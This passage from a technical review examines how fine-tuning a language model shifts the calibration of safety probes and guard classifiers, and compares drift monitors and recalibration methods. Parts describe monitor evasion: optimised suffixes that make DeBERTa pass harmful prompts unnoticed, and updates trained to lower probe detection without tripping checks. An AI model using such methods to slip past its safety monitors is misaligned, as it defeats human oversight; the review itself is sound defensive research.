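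How the probe reads the prompt may also matter. Shire and Kim repeated their test with the probe reading the last position of the input, and they also used different layers. In this repeat, the probe became too permissive for the two release updates but stayed within limits for OLMo-2.

A change of template is an artefact if the evaluator attributes its effect to fine-tuning, or tests the model with a template that the deployed system does not use. But if the operator will deploy the new model with its new template, users will experience the combined effect of the two changes, and the operator needs to know about it. Shire and Kim therefore define an update in the second phase as the weights together with the released configuration and format.

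### Sampling, truncation and scoring code

Temperature is the number that a model's logits are divided by before the softmax step. Suppose the first word of a compliant answer has a logit 2 lower than the first word of a refusal, and all other words have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the policy starts to comply with probability σ(−2), or 12%. At 0.5, the probability is σ(−4), or 1.8%. An evaluator who sampled the old policy at 0.5 and the new one at 1 would see more than six times as many compliant openings, even if fine-tuning had not changed the logits. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* as evidence that small changes such as this substantially affect measured safety.

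Length limits matter because fine-tuning can change the length of a model's answers. In the training data of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, answers averaged 676 tokens in Alpaca and one token in ARC. If an evaluation stopped every answer at 256 tokens, it would cut off much of what an Alpaca-trained model writes and nothing from an ARC-trained one. The test would then omit any harm that comes late in the Alpaca-trained model's answers. If the labeller read the full answer but the guard was given only the truncated one, the evaluation would penalise the guard for missing harm in text it never received.

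A bug in the code that computes the error rates can also create the appearance of drift. Xiao found that DonkeyRail's public code interpolated between nearby points on the ROC curve instead of counting the replies above the threshold. The ROC curve shows the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. For one version of the classifier, the published false-positive rate was 50.0%, but direct counting gives 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%. The false-positive or true-positive rate was wrong in all 21 published versions, but their AUROC was unaffected. An evaluator who compared one of these published rates with a direct count made after fine-tuning would report a large change that had not happened.

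### Shire and Kim's controls

In their own fine-tuning experiments, Shire and Kim tested for several of these artefacts.

A LoRA adapter adds nothing to the model until training starts, so attaching an untrained one should leave every activation unchanged. This check had to pass before any fine-tuning results were examined, and the activations matched the base model's bit for bit at all 17 layers. A difference would have meant that the loading or extraction code altered the scores.

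Using two types of GPU could create the appearance of drift, because they can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. When the researchers ran the same Mistral-7B model on a V100 and an A100, the activations were bit-identical at only one of 17 layers, and the result failed the tolerance set in advance. As their rule required, they extracted the affected activations again on one type of GPU, and none of their registered conclusions changed. The GPU type had very little effect on the operating point. At every layer, the false-positive rate on one GPU was between 0.9995 and 1.003 times the rate on the other, while the changes they counted as failures were at least twofold. This check covers only one model, and for four of the 18 main comparisons, the evidence that both sides ran on the same GPU type is incomplete.

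Only about ten safe prompts determine a 1% threshold, so another random selection could give a noticeably different one. Shire and Kim randomly divided the safe prompts 1,000 times and tested whether the frozen threshold missed its target by clearly more after the update than before. For a 1% target, it did in only two of seven comparisons (Mistral and Gemma-2), although the false-positive rate had at least doubled in six of the seven. For a 5% target, it did in six of seven. Shire and Kim cannot explain why the results for the two targets differ so much. I would put the most weight on Mistral and Gemma-2, because their changes stand out by both measures.

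*Overlap between training data and test prompts.* If a policy has trained on a test prompt, its hidden states and answer for that prompt may differ from those for new prompts. A filter removed 7,598 training examples from HH-harmless and 2,243 from PKU-SafeRLHF because their prompts appeared word for word in the probe's data. But the filter checked only the prompt field, and an HH-harmless example is a conversation with several user turns. The other turns used in training still contained 55 distinct items from the probe's data after 25 steps and 763 after 400.

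They then removed every matching item from the evaluation, using a broader definition of a match, and the HH-harmless result held after 25, 100 and 400 steps. The probe's error was largest after 25 steps, when the policy had seen the fewest of these items, which is also evidence against leakage. PKU-SafeRLHF contained none of them and gave similar results. The search could still have missed paraphrased copies.

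### No false alarms in calibration, 69 in the test

Xiao's experiments on DonkeyRail include a change in the false-alarm rate that a fine-tuning study could easily have misread. Xiao collected legitimate email replies from two language models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, and set a threshold for each from 192 of its replies. The rule allowed at most three false alarms among them. There were none, which under this rule can only happen if the four highest scores are equal. With the classifier and threshold frozen, Xiao then tested 192 new legitimate replies from each model:

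| | Flagged in calibration | Flagged in the test |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 (7.81%) |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 of 192 | 69 of 192 (35.94%) |

Nobody had fine-tuned either model in between. If a developer had, the obvious conclusion would have been that fine-tuning ruined the threshold.

The test material changed in two ways. The new replies answered requests built from 24 new templates, and the emails they drew on had new formats. Xiao cannot tell which change mattered because both happened at once. In an earlier run, the calibration and test replies shared their request templates, and the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms on the new replies. This suggests that the new material was responsible, but the earlier run also used a different mix of tasks.

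The 192 replies provide less evidence than their number suggests because each template accounts for eight of them. As few as two templates could have produced all 15 of Luna's false alarms. The difference between the models is also hard to interpret because Sol reasoned before answering and Luna did not.

The mix of tasks can change the false-positive rate even at a fixed threshold. At its default threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail flagged 67% of Luna's legitimate replies in the earlier run and 36% in the later one. In the earlier run, two thirds of the requests were to quote an email or reuse a template, which produces the overlap that DonkeyRail checks for. In the later run, only half were, and Luna often failed to copy the text in full, which probably lowered the rate further.

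To separate the causes, Xiao would have needed two more test sets, one with new templates and old formats and one with old templates and new formats.

### A step-by-step design

The following design separates drift caused by fine-tuning from most of the artefacts above.

1. **Choose the prompts and fix the settings.** Both policies answer the same prompts with the same template, system prompt, temperature, length limit, software and type of GPU. The evaluator searches every turn of the fine-tuning data for the test prompts. A change that remains after removing any matches points to real drift, while one that appears only on the matching prompts points to leakage.

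2. **Test the pipeline without any adaptation.** The evaluator attaches an untrained adapter to the old policy and repeats the measurement. This step can only expose faults. If the activations or scores change by more than rounding, the evaluator has to repair the set-up before going on.

3. **Sample the old policy twice.** The two sets of answers differ only by chance, so the difference between their calibration errors or error rates serves as a null. For a probe that reads only prompts, both runs would give the same activations, and repeated divisions of the prompts have to provide the null instead.

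4. **Sample the adapted policy once.** Suppose the ECE is 0.060 and 0.072 for the two old samples and 0.110 for the new one. The change is then about three to four times as large as the null difference, which points to real drift. A change of 0.015 would not. Since two samples give only a rough idea of chance variation, the evaluator should also compute a paired interval.

5. **Label all three sets together, blind.** People check a random sample from each policy, which gives the labeller's error rates t and f for each. Drift that survives the correction for these rates, or appears in the human labels alone, is probably real. If the labeller makes more mistakes on the adapted policy's outputs and the correction removes the drift, the labeller caused it. A probe on prompts needs no new labels here, because the prompts and their labels are the same for both policies.

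6. **Change one factor at a time.** If the new policy will run with a new template, the evaluator tests all four combinations of weights and template. In this invented example, the table gives false-positive rates:

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| New weights | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The new template multiplies the rate by 2.5 with either set of weights, while fine-tuning multiplies it by only 1.2 with either template. Comparing only the old system with the new one would show a threefold rise, which an evaluator could wrongly attribute mainly to fine-tuning. A large change down a column, where the template is fixed, would point to drift caused by the weights. The evaluator can test the effects of temperature and length limits in the same way.

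These steps establish whether one fine-tuned policy has drifted. A claim about a type of training, for example that safety data moves a probe's threshold more than general data does, also requires several training runs with different random seeds. Shire and Kim divided the prompts 1,000 times, but this does not show how much the result would vary if they trained the model again.

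## Can drift be noticed without labelling new outputs?

Operators can notice some drift without labelling new outputs. They can tell from unlabelled outputs that a classifier's scores have moved, but not whether the scores have become wrong. The most successful method so far avoids this problem by running old prompts, already known to be harmless, through the updated model. It flagged about 92% of the cases in which an update had at least doubled or halved a probe's false-positive rate, but it cannot detect missed harm.

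### Moved scores and wrong scores

Without labels, the operator sees only the distribution of the scores, P(S). Calibration concerns P(Y = 1 | S), and either can change without the other. In this invented example, a guard gives only two scores and is perfectly calibrated before the policy's fine-tuning. The last two columns are two possible results of the fine-tuning:

| | Before | After: scores move | After: scores stay |
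|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs scored 0.9 (unsafe among them) | 100 (90) | 500 (450) | 100 (50) |
| Outputs scored 0.1 (unsafe among them) | 900 (90) | 500 (50) | 900 (270) |
| Mean score | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Unsafe share | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| ECE of the unsafe probability | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

In the middle column, the policy complies with more harmful requests, and the guard correctly gives more responses a high score. Any monitor of the scores should raise an alarm, although calibration is still perfect. In the last column, the guard has become badly miscalibrated, but no statistic computed from the scores can show it because the number of responses with each score has not changed.

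### Quiet scores and rising errors

Something close to the last column happened in a study of toxic comments. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, trained a classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments, and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. They also trained a classifier on another collection, Jigsaw, and tested it on DynaHate, a mix of hateful and non-hateful texts, many of which people wrote to fool classifiers. Their system compares each new batch with a reference batch in seven ways:

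| What the monitor tracks | What it requires | Change on Civil Comments | Change on DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (distance between frequencies of short character sequences) | Text | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Mean entropy of the scores | Scores | +0.007 | +0.219, alarm |
| Mean toxic probability | Scores | −0.001 | +0.141, alarm |
| Share flagged as toxic | Scores | −0.001 | +0.165, alarm |
| Share of comments that attack an identity group | Human annotations | +0.033, alarm | No annotations |
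| Mean identity-attack rating | Human annotations | +0.031, alarm | No annotations |
| Share of comments that are toxic but missed | Labels | +0.012, alarm | +0.131, alarm |

Xin and colleagues conclude that a monitor of overall wording misses changes in particular harms. The Civil Comments results support this, but the score monitors missed the change too. All three alarms came from monitors that used human judgements of the new comments, so an operator without such judgements would have had no warning. For live use, Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of high-risk words, but they don't test these.

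The flagged share equals the toxic share, minus the missed comments, plus the false alarms. The flagged share fell by 0.1 percentage points while missed comments rose by 1.2, so the toxic share and the false alarms must have risen by a combined 1.1 points. Whichever of the two rose, the average scores stayed nearly the same although the true labels were different. The change is small, though. Sampling error in the 2017 figure alone is about 0.3 points, and the paper gives no interval for the difference.

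All three score monitors raised alarms on DynaHate, where the classifier was right only 56% of the time, so large failures are sometimes visible in the scores. The system acts if any monitor passes its threshold, which makes false alarms more likely. If seven independent monitors each gave a false alarm on 5% of ordinary batches, at least one would do so on about 30% of them. The paper does not measure the false-alarm rate.

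### An online monitor of the scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor for continuous traffic. It keeps the latest w scores, with w set to 100 or 200, and compares them with a fixed reference sample by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

D = maxₓ |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|,

where F_w(x) and F_ref(x) are the shares of recent and reference scores at or below x. If 4% of the reference scores and 34% of the recent ones are above 0.5, D is at least 0.30.

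The monitor recomputes D with every new score, so a threshold meant for a single test would give far too many false alarms. Leong instead simulates 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift, records the highest D in each, and sets the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. This accounts for the repeated testing, but the threshold is imprecise because it depends on roughly the second- and third-highest of 50 values.

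In the main experiment, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. Combining four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds gave 800 streams. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all of them. In 694 (87%), the alarm came after the shift began, and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift.

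Among these valid detections, the mean delay was 40 prompts for the shorter window and 46 for the longer one. The delay ranged from 24 prompts for DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned classifier, on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on prompts rewritten in Singlish. The false-alarm rate per stream of 500 harmless prompts was between 2.0% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier. These rates may be too low, because one of the 50 calibration streams held the same prompts as the control stream. Even at 2%, a system handling 100,000 exchanges a day would have roughly four false alarms daily.

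The short delays also depend on all the traffic shifting at once. In a simulation where only some of the scores changed, the monitor reached an 80% detection rate only when at least 20% of them had changed. At 12%, it detected the change 55% of the time, after an average of 1,421 scores. A fine-tune that changed 5% of answers would probably go unnoticed. A larger reference sample improves detection. When the changed share rose gradually to 30%, the monitor detected the change in four of ten streams with 100 reference scores and in all ten with 500.

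Variety in harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong added code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations to the harmless prompts, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Fine-tuning that gave the language model a new but harmless style could presumably cause similar false alarms.

The experiment mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which a working classifier should score higher. It therefore measures how soon the monitor detects a change in the scores, as Leong acknowledges, and not whether the classifier has become less accurate.

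A smaller test used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that an attack algorithm had optimised to make DeBERTa classify them as safe. DeBERTa scored the intact ones at about 0.01, similar to its scores for harmless prompts, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 streams. This evidence is weakened by the fact that 22 prompts fill only a small part of the window. Although Llama Guard 3 scored the same prompts about 0.7 higher on average than its reference prompts, its monitor raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 streams.

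Comparing DeBERTa with a classifier the attack had not targeted worked better. DeBERTa and Llama Guard 3 disagreed unusually strongly on 37 of the 49 prompts that DeBERTa passed after a similar attack. With random suffixes of the same length, they disagreed that strongly on only six. This comparison requires no labels and can work even when the first classifier's scores look normal. It fails if both classifiers make the same mistake, which is a risk after training against a safety judge.

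### An abstention layer that often failed

Leong also tested a response to the alarm, separately from the monitor. The system switches to *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of labels meant to contain the true one at least 90% of the time. It abstains unless the set holds exactly one label. A label y enters the set if 1 − p(y) ≤ q, where p(y) is the classifier's probability for y. The system chooses q so that this rule includes the true label for about 90% of the examples in a labelled calibration set.

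The 90% guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. After an alarm, the system therefore weights each calibration example x by an estimate of p_new(x) / p_old(x), so that examples resembling the new traffic count for more. The estimate comes from a logistic regression trained to tell old inputs from new ones by the classifier's embeddings. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of true labels in the sets was:

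| Classifier | Before the shift | After, without weights | After, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.910 | 0.395 | 0.785 |
| Text-Moderation | 0.880 | 0.365 | 0.370 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.890 | 0.175 | 0.190 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.915 | 0.190 | 0.195 |

For the last three classifiers, the logistic regression separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, which is easy when embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries and there are only a few hundred examples. No calibration example then resembled the new traffic, so each received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the reweighting had no effect, and the system gives no warning when this happens.

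Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on public jailbreaks from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard 3 and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this remedy on the other shifts or measure how often the system abstained. A system can reach full coverage by always returning both labels, so the gain may have come with many abstentions.

The test was also unusually hard because all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. Reweighting changes how much each calibration example counts, but it cannot add information about how the classifier scores harmful text.

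### Old prompts known to be harmless

Shire and Kim reuse old labels instead of collecting new ones. A prompt that was harmless before an update is still harmless afterwards, so the operator can run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and score them with the frozen probe. This is enough to estimate the false-positive rate, which depends only on safe items.

Their estimated-rate check takes the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores before the update (μ₀ and σ₀) and afterwards (μ₁ and σ₁). It then compares the shares of two normal distributions that lie above the frozen threshold T:

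G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The published version averages this ratio over five probes and raises an alarm if it is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Like the two-moment model, it attributes the change to a shift and a change of spread. But here the mean and spread come from different prompts than those that test the result, so an operator could use the check in practice.

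For example, suppose the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and T = 2.33. If the update raises the mean to 0.3 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.9, G is about 1.2 and the check does not raise an alarm. The false-positive rate has risen only from 1.0% to 1.2%, because the narrower spread almost cancels the shift. A KS test would raise an alarm, because D is about 0.13, and with 1,000 scores in each sample any D above 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

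Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of model update, dataset and layer. They call a combination damaged if the update at least doubled or at least halved the false-positive rate.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count of stored prompts at or above T | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| KS test on the stored prompts' scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |
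| AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The AUROC rule fails because most of these updates barely changed the ranking. The KS test detects nearly all the damage but also flags almost half of the harmless updates. The formula is only slightly better than counting the stored prompts above the threshold.

Comparing the models' hidden states directly is less reliable. A standard similarity measure, which reaches 1 for equivalent representations, was at least 0.993 at every layer between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet the probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled.

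The estimated-rate check also did well on the controlled LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, which are closer to what an operator would do to a policy. It flagged 0.959 of the damaged layers and cleared 0.988 of the undamaged ones. After Shire and Kim removed test items that had leaked into the training data, the share of undamaged layers cleared in the safety fine-tunes fell to 0.784, a drop that remains unexplained.

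The check uses no data on harmful prompts, so it cannot measure how many the probe misses. It can sometimes provide indirect evidence. The Mistral-7B-Instruct update that halved the probe's detection rate also sharply lowered its false-positive rate, which a recount of harmless prompts would show. If only the scores of harmful prompts fall, the check gives no warning.

Shire and Kim produced this failure deliberately. They trained updates to lower the probe's scores on one category of harm while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. For one of three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering the estimated-rate check or the AUROC rule. An additional check on 47 to 99 stored harmful prompts from each category flagged these updates, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack results, and no attacker tried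 to evade it.

An operator who runs a probe on prompts can therefore reuse old labels of both kinds, and could even recompute ECE on them. But the operator cannot tell from the stored prompts whether the probe works on new kinds of traffic.

In this form, the check is useless for a guard model, because the guard's scores for stored text never change. The operator could instead have the fine-tuned model answer the stored harmless prompts and assume that nearly all the answers are safe. The share of answers the guard flags would then approximate its false-positive rate on responses, but only if the assumption still holds after fine-tuning.

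### Estimating whether each verdict is wrong

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) look for signs of error in a safety classifier, such as Llama Guard 3, by training two small probes on its hidden state. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is correct, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. Training requires labelled examples, which came from GPT-5-Nano applying written safety rules, but the probes then run on new traffic without labels.

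The hidden state contains information about errors that the guard's score lacks. On one dataset, probes using the hidden state caught 70% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 had passed. Probes using only the guard's score caught 22%, because the guard had confidently classified many of these items as safe.

If S is the estimated probability that a verdict is correct, and S is calibrated on current traffic, then

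E[S | verdict] = P(verdict is correct | verdict).

If the estimated chances of error for 1,000 "safe" verdicts add up to 40, the classifier has probably passed about 40 unsafe items. But this reasoning is partly circular, since it checks one set of probabilities by assuming that another has stayed calibrated. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge this and note that drift can break the assumption. Their monitor therefore counts verdicts with suspicious estimates and raises an alarm when the count stays above its level on clean traffic.

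They tested it on recorded traffic to Llama Guard 3 by adding items from one of ten harm categories that the probes had not seen in training. The share of added items rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since the rise began, including about 420 from the new category. On clean traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 streams.

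A KS monitor on the guard's scores also detected all 100 cases, at a median share of 13.4%. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean streams, although both monitors were allowed a false-alarm rate of 30%. A looser threshold might have made it as fast as the hidden-state monitor, so the evidence does not show that reading the hidden state gives earlier alarms. The hidden state has a clearer advantage in showing which verdicts are likely to be wrong, and in which direction. In all ten categories, every first alarm came from the "safe" verdicts, which contained the missed harm.

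A monitor can miss a change in the outputs. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several harm categories one after another and updated the reference traffic each time, two of the later categories raised no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so there were no labels to show whether the guard was missing these items.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Access it requires | Main assumption | Tested on |
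|---|---|---|---|
| Leong's KS monitor | The classifier's scores on traffic | Scores of ordinary traffic stay stable unless something is wrong | Changed inputs |
| Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check | Stored harmless prompts and the updated policy's activations | Stored prompts resemble current harmless traffic, and scores are roughly normal | Real model updates and LoRA fine-tunes |
| Sandoval and Topcu's monitor | The guard's hidden state, and labels to train the probes | The error estimates still respond to mistakes on new traffic | Changed inputs |
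| Xin and colleagues' monitors | Text and scores, plus annotations or labels for particular harms | Hand-set thresholds suit the traffic | Changed inputs |

Only the estimated-rate check has been tested on real model changes. Tests that changed the inputs instead are still somewhat relevant to guard models, since fine-tuning the policy affects a guard only through the text it receives. But fine-tuning may change many of the policy's answers slightly, whereas these tests mostly introduced a new kind of harmful text. The error-estimating probes also rely on reading a guard whose weights are frozen, which keeps their inputs comparable. If an operator attached similar probes to the policy's activations, fine-tuning could disturb both the probes and the classifier they were meant to check.

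Operators who fine-tune the policy themselves also know when it changed, information that these online monitors do not use. Before release, they can have both versions answer the same prompts and compare the scores, without waiting for a window of live traffic to fill. If the scores differ, they can use the differences to choose which outputs to label first. If the scores do not differ, they still need to label a random sample, including outputs with low scores, to rule out that the scores have stayed the same but are now wrong.

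## Can calibration be restored without retraining the classifier?

An operator can often correct a frozen classifier's probabilities by applying a simple formula to its scores, or restore its false-positive rate by setting a new threshold. These corrections work best when fitted to data from the new situation. In one audit of language-model judges, 16 labelled answers from the new task helped more than 24 from an old one. These corrections don't help a classifier that has become worse at telling unsafe outputs from safe ones.

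### Formulas that correct a score

*Post-hoc calibration* changes only the classifier's output score, not its weights. Let s be the classifier's predicted probability of unsafe content and logit s the corresponding log-odds.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by one constant τ, the temperature:

g(s) = σ(logit s / τ).

A τ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a τ below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. With τ = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. A score of 0.5 stays the same and no other score crosses it, so verdicts at that threshold don't change.

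*Platt scaling*, which Agnihotri and Kapoor used on their judges, adds a second constant:

g(s) = σ(a × logit s + b).

The slope a scales the log-odds, as a temperature does, and b shifts them all by the same amount. Developers usually choose τ, or a and b, to minimise the log loss on labelled examples. Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability given to the true label.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled examples by score and averages neighbouring labels that are in the wrong order. If six examples in order of score have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it assigns them probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Its weakness is that it can assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 based on too few labels, as it does here.

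*Contextual calibration* needs no labels. The operator gives a guard model an empty input, such as a single space, and treats the answer as the guard's standing bias. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for the empty input, and renormalising, gives

logit g(s) = logit s − logit s₀,

where s₀ is the unsafe probability of the empty input. This is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −logit s₀. But a frozen guard gives the empty input the same score before and after the policy's fine-tuning, so the correction is also the same. Contextual calibration can remove a bias the guard always had, but it cannot respond to drift.

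The other three methods suit different kinds of drift, provided the operator has enough labelled outputs from the adapted policy:

| What changed | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores became too extreme, or too cautious, on both sides of 0.5 | Corrects it | Corrects it | Corrects it |
| Prevalence only | Usually cannot | Corrects it with a = 1 | Corrects it |
| All of a probe's scores moved by the same amount | Usually cannot | Corrects it with a = 1 | Corrects it |
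| Mix of responses | May help on average | Helps on average until the mix changes again | Same as Platt |
| Unsafe and safe outputs became harder to tell apart | Cannot improve detection | Cannot improve detection | Cannot improve detection |

Temperature scaling fails after a change in prevalence because it only divides the log-odds, and the correction requires adding a constant to them. Suppose unsafe outputs become rarer and the true risk at a score of 0.95 falls to 0.81. The same shift in log-odds lowers the true risk at a score of 0.05 to about 0.01. A temperature of 2 correctly changes 0.95 to 0.81 but raises 0.05 to 0.19.

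Shire and Kim found that their probes' safe scores shifted and changed in spread, which Platt scaling can also reverse. If the mean and standard deviation go from μ₀ and σ₀ to μ₁ and σ₁, setting a = σ₀/σ₁ and b = μ₀ − aμ₁ reverses the change. An operator could compute both constants from stored harmless prompts. This would restore the probabilities only if the harmful scores had moved in the same way, which nobody seems to have tested.

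### Why no increasing map can repair the ranking

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that applying a strictly increasing map g to the scores s leaves AUROC unchanged. The proof uses the fact that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which g preserves.

Applying the same strictly increasing map to every score keeps the outputs in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is if its slope a is positive. For example, if an unsafe output scores 0.3 and a safe one 0.4, Platt scaling may raise them to 0.6 and 0.7, but any threshold low enough to catch the unsafe output still flags the safe one. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it gives some outputs equal scores. An operator can also change the order between groups of outputs, such as short and long responses, by fitting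 a separate map to each group, which might help after the mix of short and long responses changes.

Recalibration also moves scores across a fixed threshold. To keep the old verdicts, the operator must replace the threshold T with its recalibrated value, g(T). In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, Platt scaling pushed many scores below a fixed threshold of 0.5. The judges then accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and the average loss from their decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728 on the study's scale.

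### Small gains for guard models

Liu and colleagues tried these corrections on their nine guards. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, and applied that temperature to every other dataset. When the guards classified responses, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight guards by 0.005 to 0.033 and raised that of MD-Judge from 0.114 to 0.145.

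The average gains on prompts come largely from XSTest, one of the seven test sets. Llama Guard's average ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.263 across all seven, but only from 0.298 to 0.291 without XSTest.

Labels from the right source worked better. Liu and colleagues took 100 examples from the training part of WildGuardMix, fitted new temperatures, and tested them on the test part:

| ECE on WildGuardMix | Uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
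|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 0.286 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 0.268 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.164 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.086 |

The mismatched temperature made two of the six results worse, while the temperature fitted on the hundred matched labels improved all six. That temperature still left most of the error, presumably because much of that error comes from confident misses that a single constant cannot correct.

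A single temperature also does little to correct differences in calibration between the monitored models. On the jailbreak responses, Llama Guard's ECE after temperature scaling still ranged from 0.089 for Llama 2 to 0.469 for Solar. For Llama Guard 3, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the pooled responses from 0.208 to 0.088, but the average ECE across the ten models fell only from 0.278 to 0.258. Having few responses per model inflates both averages, but an operator monitoring one of those models should not expect as large an improvement as in the pooled responses.

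Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts when no labels are available. The results for Llama Guard 3 suggest a more cautious reading:

| Prompt dataset | Share unsafe | ECE before | ECE after contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100% | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 0.076 | 0.041 |
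| Aegis | 65% | 0.334 | 0.263 |
| XSTest | 44% | 0.139 | 0.080 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 0.205 | 0.150 |
| OpenAI moderation | 31% | 0.139 | 0.283 |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 0.145 | 0.217 |

Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt an unsafe probability of only 0.095. After contextual calibration, any prompt that used to score above 0.095 scores above 0.5, so the guard flags far more prompts. This helps where unsafe prompts are common but hurts where they are rare, as in ordinary traffic. The effect is more extreme for WildGuard, which gives a blank prompt a score of 0.005. Contextual calibration lowered its ECE on HarmBench from 0.063 to 0.001 but raised it on the OpenAI prompts from 0.338 to 0.587.

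Contextual calibration improved only two of the nine guards on responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that an empty input gives a poor estimate of the bias when the real input is a long exchange.

### Labels from an old task and from the new one

Afrin and Shihab measured how well a calibration correction fitted on one task works on others. Their classifiers were language-model judges that read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, then wrote the probability that the candidate was correct. The study covered eight tasks, including school mathematics, programming and summarisation. For each of eight small judges, they fitted a correction on each task and applied it to the other seven, for a total of 448 transfers.

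The prompts changed in each transfer, but the judge and the model that wrote the answers stayed the same. The labels concern correctness, not safety. The study is therefore indirect evidence about fine-tuning, but it compares old labels with new ones more directly than any other work described here. Each old task supplied 24 labelled answers and each new task supplied 16, and the researchers tested the result on 24 further answers.

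They then repeated all 448 transfers on answers from a second model, Llama-3.2-1B instead of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives the average change in the Brier score, where negative is better, and the share of transfers that the correction made worse:

| Correction | Labels from | Change, first answer model | Made worse | Change, second answer model | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One old task | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
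| Platt | One old task | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
| Isotonic | One old task | −0.078 | 33% | −0.113 | 22% |
| Temperature | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 | 9% |
| Temperature | New task | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |
| Platt | New task | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |

With the first answer model, the 95% interval for Platt scaling fitted on an old task runs from −0.149 to +0.005, so even its average benefit is uncertain. This is probably because the constant b partly reflects how often answers were correct on the old task. Temperature scaling has no such constant to carry over. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope a also fell almost to zero, so the fitted map returned nearly the same probability for every answer.

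The best correction lowered the eight judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, mostly by making poor judges less certain. The corrected score is barely better than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always answering 0.5.

Better judges give a clearer picture of what new labels can do. Afrin and Shihab also tested four judges with seven to nine billion parameters, in 224 transfers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 56. Adding the reported changes to the starting scores gives these Brier scores:

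| Judges | Uncorrected | Platt, labels from an old task | Platt, labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight judges, 1.1 to 7 billion parameters | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four judges, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

For the four larger judges, correcting with old labels worsened the Brier score by 0.018 on average, while correcting with new labels improved it by 0.118. An outdated correction can therefore do more harm when the classifier is already reasonably good. Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive because its last step is based on one judge.

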